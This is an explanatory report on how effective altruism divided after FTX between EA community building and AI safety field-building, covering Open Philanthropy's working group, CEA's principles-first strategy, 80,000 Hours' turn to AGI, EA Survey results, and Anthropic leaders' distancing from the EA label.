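People who wanted effective altruism to recover disagreed about what to recruit newcomers into. Community building recruits and supports people under the EA name, whichever cause they later choose, while field-building recruits and trains people for one field, here AI safety, without asking them to join EA. Both were under way before FTX failed. In 2023 EA's largest funder and its main organizations began discussing how to divide their effort between the two, and by 2025 CEA and 80,000 Hours had made opposite choices.

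### AI safety's own programs

Several of the best-known programs that bring people into AI safety are older than the scandal, and EA funders paid for them:

| Program | Began | What it offers | EA-linked funder | Older than the FTX collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 2018 | Research projects in teams | Long-Term Future Fund | Yes |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, later run by BlueDot Impact | 2021 | Online courses | Open Philanthropy | Yes |
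| MATS | Late 2021 | Research under a mentor | Open Philanthropy | Yes |
| Redwood Research's machine learning bootcamp | Early 2022 | Intensive technical training | Open Philanthropy | Yes |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, with groups at Harvard and MIT | 2022 | Courses, retreats and workshops for students | Open Philanthropy | Yes |
| Horizon Fellowship | 2022 | Placements in American policy jobs | Open Philanthropy | Yes |
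| Bay Area conference on global catastrophic risks | 2024 | A version of EA Global for one group of causes | Open Philanthropy, through CEA | No |
| Kairos | 2024 | Mentoring and money for student groups | Open Philanthropy | No |

The Long-Term Future Fund is one of the EA Funds. MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which worked on several threats to humanity's survival.

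AI safety already had its own courses, research fellowship and student groups when FTX went bankrupt. CEA itself started both of the later additions and ran the conference as an experiment.

### The argument for recruiting directly into AI safety

In June 2023, an organizer argued that people who could do both EA community building and AI safety field-building well should usually choose field-building. The organizer had done both, first running Stanford's EA group and later helping to set up the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and MIT's AI safety group. The argument depends on the assumption that reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is probably the most effective way to do good. Readers who would rather see students go into global health therefore have little reason to accept the conclusion, even if the rest of the argument is sound.

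The most concrete evidence came from MIT, where AI safety programs received about five times as many applications as EA programs after similar amounts of advertising. About two dozen students who were top performers in international science and mathematics competitions or had a lot of research experience joined the AI safety programs, while very few such students joined the EA ones. The organizer believed the pattern was similar, though less extreme, at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge.

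An EA course that gets a fifth as many applicants as an AI safety course can do as much for AI safety only if each applicant is five times as likely to end up doing useful work in the field. The organizer had no figures on how likely that was, because the AI safety groups were too new. The applicant numbers come from some of the world's strongest technical universities in the year ChatGPT came out, so the ratio of AI safety applicants to EA applicants could be much lower elsewhere.

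The organizer also thought that people don't need to be altruists to work on AI safety. Some may want to protect their own families from AI, and the organizer guessed that altruism wasn't the main motive for many people already in the field. But one researcher can only slightly change the odds of a catastrophe, so a self-interested person may decide that a better-paid job makes more sense. Ethical commitment could therefore matter more over a whole career than when someone signs up for a course.

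The organizer thought AI safety groups could still teach much of what was valuable in EA. Their members have to choose between technical research, policy and other work, which means comparing how much good each would do. Focusing on a particular subject also gives student organizers skills they can use later, and AI safety had attracted more graduate students and professors than EA had. The organizer conceded that the AI safety groups had emphasized careful, open-minded reasoning less, and that raising the topic there felt slightly unnatural.

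AI safety field-building only partly answers Banerjee's complaint that EA groups steered students toward AI. An AI safety group's name shows which cause it has chosen, so nobody joins expecting a neutral comparison of causes. But its members may never compare AI with malaria, so a student who would have been an excellent malaria researcher might not find that out.

The organizer also gave EA's scandals as a reason to recruit under a different name, but not a strong one. Students at top universities had reacted to them much less than expected, and many saw FTX as an example of how crazy crypto was. The organizer thought a different name might also make spending look less odd, since salaries for students and retreats at large venues seem stranger from a group that describes itself as altruistic than from one that trains people for a technical field.

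Even if field-building recruits well, it could speed up the technology it is meant to make safe, because people who learn about powerful AI may go and build it. The organizer thought this had probably happened in the past. But because so many people were already excited about AI by 2023, the organizer guessed that field-building might be worth doing even if it sent more than ten people into making AI more capable for each one it sent into safety. Others in the field thought field-building would do harm even at a much better ratio.

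A commenter objected that EA would be putting all its eggs in one "highly speculative basket" and might not survive if fears about AI proved overblown. Another replied that the argument was only about where to put additional resources, and that Jessica McCurdy of CEA had written a companion piece in favor of EA groups. The organizer did want EA community building to continue. Many of the people the organizer expected to be most useful to AI safety had joined EA before switching to AI.

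### Open Philanthropy's working group

In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy invited a small group to discuss the same choice. The FTX collapse, rapid progress in AI and wider acceptance that AI could be dangerous had prompted the discussion. He invited his colleagues Claire Zabel and James Snowden, along with Max Dalton and Nicole Ross of CEA, Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours, and MacAskill. Another colleague staffed the group. They exchanged memos, met twice, and then rated proposals from 0 to 10 in an anonymous survey.

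On the main question, seven of the eight respondents favored shifting recruitment somewhat toward particular causes. They chose between 6 and 8 on a scale where 0 meant recruiting only under the EA name, 5 meant no change, and 10 meant recruiting only for particular causes. The other respondent chose 3. All eight wanted CEA to replace one of its three annual conferences with one about AI or threats to humanity's survival, at least as a trial. They agreed that the movement should keep the words "effective altruism". On average, they rated the damage to EA's brand at 4.5, where 5 meant moderate and 10 meant catastrophic.

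Other proposals divided them:

| Proposal or claim | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA should give the EA Forum a name without "EA" | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| CEA should run only conferences about particular causes | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on longtermism and existential risk | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Open Philanthropy should start a separate program to fund EA for its own sake | 5 | 1 | 2 |
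| Much EA outreach understates how far existential risk motivates it, in a way that is a problem | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Three-quarters of a group drawn from the leadership of EA's organizations thought that a significant part of EA's outreach wasn't candid enough about why people did it. Some members who prioritized global poverty agreed, and one called 80,000 Hours' presentation "a bit disingenuous", though not intentionally.

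These were quick guesses by eight people, half of whom worked for one funder. Commenters pointed out that none of the eight represented animal welfare or the people who ran local groups. One commenter, from EA's New York group, feared that funders would let experienced organizations wither and then pay for new ones to do similar work. Another asked whether "cause-specific" simply meant AI safety. A third asked whether the eight had considered that building an AI safety movement might do more harm than good.

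The working group had no power to make decisions, but Open Philanthropy's team for longtermist community growth expected to spend proportionally more on particular causes and less on EA. The team had been moving that way before the group met.

### CEA commits to principles

Zach Robinson took over CEA the following year, after a search in which its board had been open to a change of direction. He decided against closing CEA, splitting it up, renaming it or turning it into an AI organization. In August 2024 Robinson announced that it would take a "principles-first" approach, organizing the community around EA's general principles and not around one cause. He named four principles:

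- Scope sensitivity: saving a thousand lives matters much more than saving ten.
- Scout mindset: people should try to find out what is true, even when it counts against their own ideas.
- Impartiality: help should go to those who need it most, including distant people, animals and future generations.
- Recognition of tradeoffs: time and money are limited, so people have to set priorities.

Robinson argued that many people ask how to do more good before they care about any particular problem, and that a campaign about a single cause would never reach them. He was one of them. A friend had spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, but he had dismissed AI safety as a delusion of privileged technology workers in the Bay Area. He then took a job at Open Philanthropy because he wanted to help others as much as possible, and spent many hours there talking to people who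 worried about AI. These people were often also vegans who gave 10% of their income to the poor, and he gradually changed his mind.

He also thought a community united by principles could adapt as the world changed. People recruited only to make AI safe might be poorly prepared for other questions, such as whether AI systems can suffer. People working on different causes could also learn from one another. AI safety advocates had asked animal welfare campaigners how to press companies to adopt voluntary standards, and Robinson doubted they would have met without EA.

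His own story also shows a weakness in the MIT figures, because a count of applications to an AI safety course would have recorded him as uninterested. But one chief executive's path can't show how common such people are.

Robinson acknowledged several arguments against his approach. A community that spans many causes spreads the damage from a scandal, so misconduct by someone in AI safety can hurt animal campaigners who have never met them. EA's principles can encourage people to maximize too single-mindedly or exhaust themselves. And if one cause is far more important than the rest, an organization that concentrates on it can build expertise and contacts that a general one can't. He thought both approaches should exist, and didn't claim to know which deserved more money.

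In practice CEA didn't treat all causes equally. A third of the main-stage content at its 2023 EA Global conferences covered several causes or none. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animals. Existential risk therefore took up about 43% of all main-stage content. CEA's introductory course spent three weeks on global health and animals and three on longtermism and AI.

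This is partly because most of CEA's funding came from an Open Philanthropy team that focused on dangers from new technologies. Robinson said he would feel wrong using that money for a conference purely about animal welfare. He also said that deferring to experts could become circular, since CEA could cite surveys of people at an annual leaders' meeting to justify a focus on existential risk, then invite more people who worked on it to the next meeting. He wanted more varied funding, but he refused to match CEA's priorities to those of EA's members, whom he saw as "CEA's team, not its customers".

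Besides growth, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026 aimed to improve EA's reputation, find more donors, and strengthen CEA itself. The work on reputation went slowly. CEA began 2025 with one full-time communications employee, aimed to have seven by the end of the year, and finished with three after hiring five people and losing three. In its report on 2025, CEA said that some job candidates were nervous about the damage to EA's reputation. It also reported that public opinion of EA had at least stabilized, though probably not because of CEA.

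### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours announced its change of direction on the EA Forum in March 2025, eight days before CEA published its strategy. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the version on its own website, says staff thought AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030. Governments hadn't yet settled the laws and norms for it, so there was limited time to influence them.

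80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it had spread its effort more widely than that ranking implied. In 2023 the host of its podcast had reassured listeners that about half of the next year's episodes would have nothing to do with AI. Now it planned to focus nearly all its new publications on helping AGI go well. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons could still qualify if AI made those dangers worse. 80,000 Hours would keep its old articles online but promote them less, set a higher bar for listing jobs outside AI, and do less to build the EA community.

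The change also made 80,000 Hours more candid, as most of the 2023 working group had wanted. Bowerman, who had been in that group, became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in January 2024, according to the organisation's review of 2023 to mid-2025. The organisation became independent of Effective Ventures on 1 April 2025.

Many members were sorry to lose a careers service that covered every cause. In the comments on the announcement, one member who found the new direction valuable still wanted 80,000 Hours to launch it under another name and keep a smaller version of the old service. No new project could quickly replace the old service's thirteen years of experience, trusted name and high search ranking. The commenter added that if a catastrophe might be five years away, the world needed nuclear and pandemic experts doing their best work now, whether or not they agreed about AI.

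A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still start one. But it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and website, and the website didn't reflect how urgent they thought AI was. Other organizations, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, already advised people on other causes. This reply answers the charge of dishonesty well, but it is less reassuring for students who aren't yet sure what to work on, because newcomers are much more likely to find 80,000 Hours than the smaller organizations.

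Others worried about what would happen if AI progress slowed. Untanglerfish, a commenter on the EA Forum, suggested that 80,000 Hours publicly commit to returning to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if models failed a particular test by 2030. 80,000 Hours said it would look for signs that its plan was failing, but its announcement gave no thresholds. After January 2026 it kept its strategy but changed "AGI by 2030" on its website to "AGI within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

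The new direction has brought growth. *80,000 Hours' Half-year update* (2026) reports a staff of 50 and more than three million views for a video about an AI chatbot's antisemitic outburst. A survey of 91 organizations also found about 181 new placements through the 80,000 Hours job board, which lists fellowships such as MATS and Horizon as well as jobs. An AI-focused careers service now sends people straight to the separate AI safety programs, so they don't have to pass through an EA group.

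In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) still describes itself as "cause-neutral", meaning it would change its focus if it stopped believing AI was the most pressing problem. It considers itself part of the EA ecosystem but wants to reach a much wider audience than EA's members.

### What members thought the priorities should be

EA's members had been moving toward AI for years, though not as far as 80,000 Hours. Global health and poverty was clearly their top cause in 2015. Concern about AI rose steadily in the following EA Surveys, and by 2024 the two were level. About 1,850 people rated each cause in that survey:

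| Cause | Top priority |
|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% |
| Animal welfare | 21% |
| Biosecurity | 15% |

About 70% of respondents considered AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty. Between 2022 and 2024, AI and animal welfare were the only causes to gain support.

When asked to divide EA's resources, respondents gave on average about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. Highly engaged respondents gave 39% to longtermist causes and less engaged respondents gave 30%, so even the highly engaged group was far from wanting a movement devoted to AI. The main-stage content at CEA's 2023 conferences was weighted more toward existential risk than either group's preferred spending, although a conference program needn't match a budget.

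Support for AI safety rose, but the survey can't show whether people changed their minds or whether newcomers replaced members with other priorities. The rise suggests that the people most worried about AI weren't leaving EA much faster than everyone else, though enough others changing their minds could have offset such departures. The survey ended months before 80,000 Hours announced its new focus, so it can't show how members reacted to that.

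Respondents also somewhat agreed, on average, that they had learned a lot from members with different priorities. This supports Robinson's claim that people learn from those who work on different causes. An AI safety group would offer fewer conversations across causes.

### Losing sight of the goal

Matt Reardon, who had described a "tidal wave" of people leaving the EA identity for AI safety, thought 80,000 Hours' decision was the clearest example. He saw comparing causes as the core of EA and thought 80,000 Hours was now treating that comparison as finished. He accepted that broad alliances sometimes require people to drop a label, but he feared they would also forget why they had cared about AI.

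Reardon pointed to BlueDot's introductory course, whose most accessible reading on the risks of AI covered discrimination, copyright and malfunctioning cars before threats to humanity's survival. He had met people who finished the course apparently unaware of those threats. He also thought AI safety organizations were taking on safer, more conventional questions to gain influence, which they planned to use later for what really mattered. Politicians often make the same plan, and many never go on to use their influence that way.

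A commenter described how this could happen. An organization may keep gathering influence until it is too late to use it. It may hire people for their connections, its culture may shift slightly, and the staff who most dislike the shift may leave, which makes the next change easier. Its staff may also want the respect of the people around them, and worrying about human extinction brings little respect outside EA.

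Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours agreed that the problem was central to EA, but replied that people and organizations have always had to aim at intermediate outcomes because nobody can plan around "the good" directly. A malaria charity, for example, counts nets without constantly reconsidering whether malaria matters. This is a fair defense of having a focus, but Reardon's concern is that AI safety is a much vaguer target than delivering nets, so an organization can drift far from preventing catastrophe and still say it works on AI safety. His evidence was a few conversations and a partly fictionalized account of a retreat, and he didn't think the movement had reached a crisis.

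### Growth and open questions

In May 2026 hbesceli, who had worked at CEA for five years and later at one of the EA Funds, argued that CEA wasn't really following its choice to put principles first. hbesceli said CEA judged itself mainly by how many members EA had, when putting principles first would mean judging itself by whether those members reasoned honestly and openly.

hbesceli managed CEA's grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021. CEA decided whether to renew a grant largely by checking whether the group's members had gotten jobs CEA considered useful. Organizers also gave those members career advice, so their funding could depend on what the members decided. hbesceli compared this to a university counselor who keeps their job only if students enter certain careers. This is a convincing example of how a sensible measure can corrupt advice, though hbesceli couldn't say how much organizers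 had changed their behavior.

The essay also argued that CEA had treated FTX as a branding problem when it was a problem of trust. Leaders had promoted Bankman-Fried, so members had good reason to trust them less, and better publicity wouldn't change that. The evidence for the wider claim that EA was "dying" was weaker, consisting mostly of Twitter posts and the behavior of hbesceli's acquaintances.

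McCurdy, by then in charge of growth at CEA, replied that a question nobody acts on doesn't help anyone. She said CEA needed numbers to see whether people were acting, and asked for evidence of where its work was harming the community. Tristan Katz, a member in Switzerland, compared community builders to science teachers, who explain what researchers have found and still encourage students to question it. Others doubted that EA's conclusions were nearly as secure as those of cell biology, and Katz suggested economics or conservation biology as a better comparison.

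Koehler thought EA had gone through a "fallow period" after FTX but was back. Experienced members had stopped using the Forum and attending local groups, but still donated, did useful work and talked with friends about how to do good. Koehler accepted that there was now less open debate, and thought this was because people who expect powerful AI soon feel they have to act while still uncertain. If so, part of what hbesceli regretted came from beliefs about AI and would have happened whatever CEA did about growth.

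James Herbert of EA Netherlands asked how much weight hbesceli gave to the 2024 EA Survey, in which satisfaction was fairly stable. Another commenter pointed out that the growth strategy had barely begun when the survey was run. Neither side has had better data since. CEA still plans "much more ambitious goals" for growth from 2027.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought both sides had overlooked the AI company Anthropic. He thought it had become EA's unofficial cultural, financial and leadership center, and that the rest of the movement might end up mainly supplying it with recruits. He saw this as another reason not to judge student groups by the jobs their members get. Someone replied that Anthropic accounted for a tiny share of the jobs 80,000 Hours recommended, and that its financial importance to EA still lay in the future, with many members hoping it would go public and create rich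 new donors. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought Anthropic wasn't EA's cultural center yet but could become so if it supplied most of the movement's money. That worried him because he considered typical views at Anthropic far too reckless about AI.

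## Organizations and people who dropped the name

Anthropic's president called "effective altruism" an outdated term about a year before Richard Ngo described the company as EA's unofficial center. Other people and organizations had also moved away from the name since FTX failed, in ways that are easy to confuse. A person can remove the words from a biography without hiding anything, and an organization can change its name for reasons unrelated to EA. Denying or playing down a link is more serious because the denial may be false.

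### Leaving the words out

Most people who stop using the name do it quietly. By the end of 2023, 31% of survey respondents had stopped saying "EA", and probably few of them announced it. Readers can't tell from a current biography whether it used to mention EA. An old copy of the page might show when the mention was removed, but not whether the person was embarrassed, had changed jobs, or expected readers to misunderstand. A commenter on *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* compared admitting to being in EA with telling someone who only knows about Mormons that you are a Christian.

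Most AI safety organizations never had "effective altruism" in their names. None of the eight recruitment and training programs in the previous section did, and six of them started before the scandal, so those six can't have chosen their names in reaction to it.

80,000 Hours has shifted its focus to AI but still considers itself part of the EA ecosystem. CEA kept "effective altruism" in its name and grew in 2025, so the name didn't prevent a recovery, though CEA might have grown faster or slower under a different one.

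### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder, changed its name on 18 November 2025. It gave a more ordinary reason than wanting to get away from EA, though the change is easy to read as another such attempt because the organization had funded so much of the movement.

According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its first communications director arrived in the summer of 2024 and began reviewing how the organization presented itself. The leadership team debated the name in February 2025. They hired a naming agency but agreed to keep the old name and just improve the website unless they found a new one they loved.

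Coefficient Giving considered changing its name mainly because it had begun to work for many donors. For most of its history it had acted as the outsourced staff of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and many outsiders thought the two were the same thing. This made it harder to find other rich people to advise. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving reported that it had directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna puts the 2025 figure at over $200 million and says the name marks a new chapter as an "explicitly multidonor organization".

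People also confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organizations. Some journalists thought it was part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees thought it was the Open Society Foundations. The word "open" had also become less accurate. In its early years, the organization published notes from nearly every conversation its staff had with experts, but found this impractical as it grew.

Neither the announcement nor the post about the name mentions effective altruism. But staff raised the subject themselves on the EA Forum the same day, telling members that the relationship with effective altruism hadn't changed and that they would keep funding organizations such as CEA. The money now comes from funds with more general names. The Effective Giving and Careers Fund supports EA work related to global health and wellbeing, and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund supports EA work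 on catastrophic risks.

EA is more prominent in the Associated Press article *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* (2025), which describes the organization as a major supporter of the movement and explains EA over several paragraphs. Tuna told the reporter that most of the organization's funding partners were not part of the EA community. Outside donors had given more than $300 million over the previous two years, mostly for global health.

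Neither Tuna nor the Associated Press gives a wish to talk less about EA as a reason for the new name, though a funder in that position might well have one. The stated reasons are enough to explain the change. "Open Philanthropy" didn't contain the words "effective altruism", so replacing it didn't remove a reference to EA, and an organization trying to escape EA is unlikely to have promised to keep funding it.

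### What Anthropic's leaders said

Anthropic's ties to EA are much more personal. Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and GiveWell and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, once shared a house with Karnofsky. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined early and works on the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was formerly married to William MacAskill. Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were early investors.

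On 28 March 2025, *Wired* published a profile of Anthropic by Steven Levy. When he asked about EA, Daniela Amodei told him she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and didn't identify with the terminology, which seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

Two days later, burner2 argued on the EA Forum in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (2025) that these remarks were misleading even if each was literally true. A reader who knew nothing else might think Anthropic was like Google, where you occasionally meet an effective altruist. burner2 didn't mind if the Amodeis chose not to identify with EA, and didn't want Anthropic to call itself an EA organization. It would have been enough to answer that many people there were "motivated by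 EA principles".

The post listed further connections, and Lorenzo Buonanno, another Forum user, replied to them one by one:

| Connection | Buonanno's reply |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and later advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions | This was more than ten years ago, when EA was a very different community |
| Askell was the 67th person to sign the pledge | This was also long ago, and many early signatories don't consider themselves part of EA |
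| Many early and senior employees identified with EA or had worked for EA organizations | Askell had said that she had met effective altruists there |
| All three members of a trust with some control over the company had links to EA, and one was CEA's chief executive, Zach Robinson | One of the others ran a charity that GiveWell had funded, which doesn't make her an effective altruist |
| The founders had promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company | Plenty of people outside EA give to charity and want to improve the world |

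Buonanno compared Anthropic to a company that a Catholic starts with money from other Catholics. If the founder has lost their faith ten years later, they can honestly say that neither they nor the company is Catholic, even if some staff are. He thought EA shouldn't make everyone who was ever involved answer for it for life.

The comparison defends the right to stop identifying with something well, but it is less good at showing that the connection was in the past. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic two months before the profile came out, and the head of CEA sat on Anthropic's trust at the time. Buonanno himself accepted that one tie was closer than he had thought, after he found that Open Philanthropy had been the main funder of the GiveWell-backed charity for many years. Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, said that people were free to change what they identified as, but he objected to "clumsy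 attempts" to play down the past.

### Never having taken the label

Daniela Amodei's remark about not being an expert drew the most criticism. Nick Laing, a commenter, found the couple's 2017 wedding page, where they wrote that they were "both excited about effective altruism", defined it much as the movement does, and asked guests to give to charities that GiveWell recommended. Several people thought using a wedding page against someone was unkind. Others replied that the public has a legitimate interest in the affiliations of people who run a leading AI company, and that the criticism was about her statement to a journalist, not her private life.

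The page is good evidence that she knew and liked EA in 2017, but weaker evidence that she lied, because someone can be excited about a movement without being an expert on it. One commenter also warned against assuming that people share their spouse's expertise. She hadn't called herself an effective altruist, either. A later profile of Anthropic reported that the Amodeis had never publicly embraced the label, despite the company's deep roots in EA. If so, it is wrong to count them among the people who stopped calling themselves effective altruists after FTX.

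Amodei's description of the term to Levy as "outdated" is hard to defend, since CEA, its conferences and thousands of members were using it at the time. Askell's remark is easier to defend, because a company can employ many effective altruists without making EA part of how it runs. In January 2026 she wrote on Twitter that what she had said was true, that it came from a longer and better explanation, and that she had no control over how much of it *Wired* printed. She also does not seem to have been hiding her own past, since a commenter noticed in April 2025 that her personal website still prominently mentioned her membership of Giving What We Can.

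An Anthropic employee who identified with EA replied that they knew many colleagues who did too. The employee considered Anthropic "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though far less so than an actual EA organization. They thought the two quotations were misleading in isolation and wouldn't have said those things themselves, but they also thought it very hard to look good when a journalist searches someone's public statements for the most damning ones.

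burner2 suspected that Anthropic had made a deliberate decision to distance itself, probably because of EA's poor reputation in some circles. One commenter objected that the title implied a pattern of dishonesty while the post showed only a couple of ambiguous remarks from one article. That was a fair objection in 2025. There is now better evidence of a pattern of distancing. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO as face of AI*, report that Anthropic "has been working to distance itself" from EA and that Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member. This doesn't establish why the company did so, or that anyone lied.

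Daniela Amodei has since given a more careful answer, comparing Anthropic's position to that of people whose views overlap with a political ideology but who don't belong to a party. This acknowledges the overlap, which was most of what burner2 had asked for. Some Forum users welcomed her answer as warmer than the *Wired* remarks, while others thought the company had just found a better way to protect its reputation.

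### How distancing can look evasive

Playing down a link that anyone can check risks drawing more attention to it. Levy put the *Wired* quotations next to the facts about Karnofsky and MacAskill, so readers could see the contrast. Buonanno thought the quotations were less misleading because the article supplied this background. burner2 replied that Levy deserved the credit for that.

Matt Reardon thought that evasive answers confirm what hostile critics already believe. He advised people who have left EA to say that they used to belong and explain what changed. He also claimed that hardly anyone cares about EA except its members and a few critics acting in bad faith. Neel Nanda, another commenter, disagreed. He said that many people in AI and technology associated EA with Bankman-Fried and blamed it, wrongly in his view, for the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI. Reardon conceded that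 he had overstated this, but guessed that no more than about 20% of people in technology had heard of EA.

Nanda's objection explains why a company might want some distance from EA, but it doesn't make evasiveness more effective. A denial won't reassure people who have never heard of EA, and those who dislike it probably already know about the connections.

Another member argued that distance between Anthropic and EA was good for both. Bankman-Fried had talked about EA constantly when it helped his business, and the movement suffered when he turned out to be a criminal. If Anthropic had a scandal too, EA would be safer for not having tied its reputation to the company. Someone replied that Anthropic could keep its distance without anyone implying that they barely knew what EA was. Its leaders could say, for example, that the two overlapped somewhat and that EA was "a nice philosophy for the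 most part", but that it didn't guide the company.

Playing down the ties also makes it harder for outsiders to account for conflicts of interest. Jason, a Forum user, worried that hoping for donations from Anthropic's founders and employees could make members too gentle with the company or too hard on its rival OpenAI, and that policymakers would have good reason to discount what EA organizations said about either. Policymakers who discover a connection after it was denied are more likely to disregard the advice altogether than those who knew about it from the start.

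### The cost to those who stay

Ben West, formerly of CEA, worried about people who benefit from EA without saying so. He described EA's money, recruits and community as a commons, or shared resource. If organizations draw staff and funding from it but never say that it helped them, donors and volunteers will underestimate its value and support it too little. This is a free-rider problem, because each organization is better off if others maintain the resource.

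A reputation can suffer in the same way. Suppose outsiders associate 100 people with EA, and ten of them have been involved in scandals. If 40 of the others stop using the name, the share involved in scandals rises from 10% to 17%, though nobody has behaved any worse. This makes the name slightly more embarrassing and gives the next person a stronger reason to drop it. Marcus Abramovitch, who described himself as "a proud EA", argued that cautious people had damaged the brand in roughly this way after FTX, each avoiding a small personal risk but leaving everyone else worse off.

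Buonanno doubted that Anthropic was taking more than it gave. He pointed out that its early investors had made a great deal of money, at least on paper, that its founders had promised to give away most of their shares, and that its researchers published work on AI safety. He also didn't see why hiring people should count as taking from EA when they believed the job was the best way for them to do good. West agreed that Anthropic gave something back and said he would reword his comment, but he still thought that statements like those in *Wired* left people unaware of how much such companies gained from the community. The Anthropic employee added that much of the strongest opposition to the company also comes from people in EA.

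An organization can support EA with money, public credit, or both. Coefficient Giving left EA out of its main announcements but pays for much of the commons. It does more to maintain the commons than someone who proudly calls themselves an effective altruist but gives no time or money. West's argument is strongest against organizations that provide neither money nor public credit.

Members who criticize people for hiding their links to EA can also discourage others from forming such links. In the same discussion, West wrote that a "non-trivial number" of people he had wanted to hire for leadership jobs in EA had declined for reasons such as not wanting the Forum to pick over their personal lives. If members treat every old pledge or wedding page as evidence of a link, people might reasonably avoid creating such records.

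### Did distance protect Anthropic?

In September 2026, a memo attacking EA circulated in the White House. It named both Amodeis among the people who had built the movement's network, even though Anthropic had tried to distance itself from EA. The memo's writer, a political adviser to President Trump who worked outside the White House, cited family and professional ties, which the memo called "The Anthropic knot".

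This fits the earlier prediction that distancing would help least where the old ties were well documented. A hostile writer can cite Daniela Amodei's marriage and her brother's pledge, which are public knowledge, whether or not she calls herself an effective altruist. But candor might not have helped either. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Dario Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on AI safety, and both would have been the same without any ties to effective altruism. Distancing may also have worked with other audiences, such as customers or job applicants who never made the connection.

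There is little sign that the *Wired* remarks hurt Anthropic much within EA. Afterward, burner2 trusted the company less, and their post received a vote score of 319, but people with close links to EA kept joining the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced in November that he was leaving the funder after almost seven years to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it.

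The damage to those who kept the name is harder to see. If each departure had noticeably added to the name's stigma, public opinion of EA should have worsened as people dropped it, but CEA reported that it had at least stabilized. The effect could still be limited to people who know the movement well enough to notice who has left. The nervous candidates for CEA's communications jobs, who would have had to use the name every day, may have been among them.

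## Hostility to the name from disputes over AI

Most of the people who attacked effective altruism in 2026 objected mainly to what they thought EA was doing about AI, not to fraud or harassment. This kind of hostility became prominent in November 2023, a year after FTX failed, and it would have given some people a reason to avoid the name even if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

### The removal of Sam Altman

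On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Only one of the four directors who had voted to remove him kept a seat. Of the three directors who left, Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and Tasha McCauley had been on the board of Effective Ventures.

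The directors gave no details at the time, so commentators supplied their own explanation, that effective altruists afraid of AI had tried to stop Altman from building it. Longterm Wiki's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy, effective altruism*, a summary of a Semafor article, describes a clash between EA-aligned directors and Altman's pursuit of growth. Later evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development hadn't led to their decision. By then, many people in technology had blamed EA.

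Articles about the dispute often mentioned FTX. Bankman-Fried had been convicted only two weeks earlier, and *The Wall Street Journal* called the events at OpenAI "another blow" to EA. When an EA Forum user searched for "Effective Altruism OpenAI", the top five results all mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried, though one was a Reddit thread where the mention came from a commenter. Another was a year-old *Wired* essay by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. She published it less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and used the scandal to introduce a complaint about EA's influence on AI research.

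The results from Twitter were less clear. A second user read posts about effective altruism and didn't reach one about FTX until the 36th. The first user sorted the posts by date and found three about FTX in the first ten, but the second user did the same and found none in the first 40. The second user also pointed out that journalists can mention FTX a lot without changing what anyone thinks of EA.

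The OpenAI dispute did much less damage among members than FTX did, judging by the reasons for dissatisfaction they gave Rethink Priorities a few weeks after the dispute.

### Fights over regulation

Critics began accusing EA of buying political influence before Altman's removal. In October 2023, *Politico* reported that a "billionaire-backed network" had placed AI advisers around Washington, many through the Horizon Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy funded. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) presented this as an effort to get policies that favored Silicon Valley.

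The following April, Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* accused the movement of using global poverty to attract people and then turning them toward fears about AI. Most members of Open Philanthropy's 2023 working group had already conceded part of this criticism.

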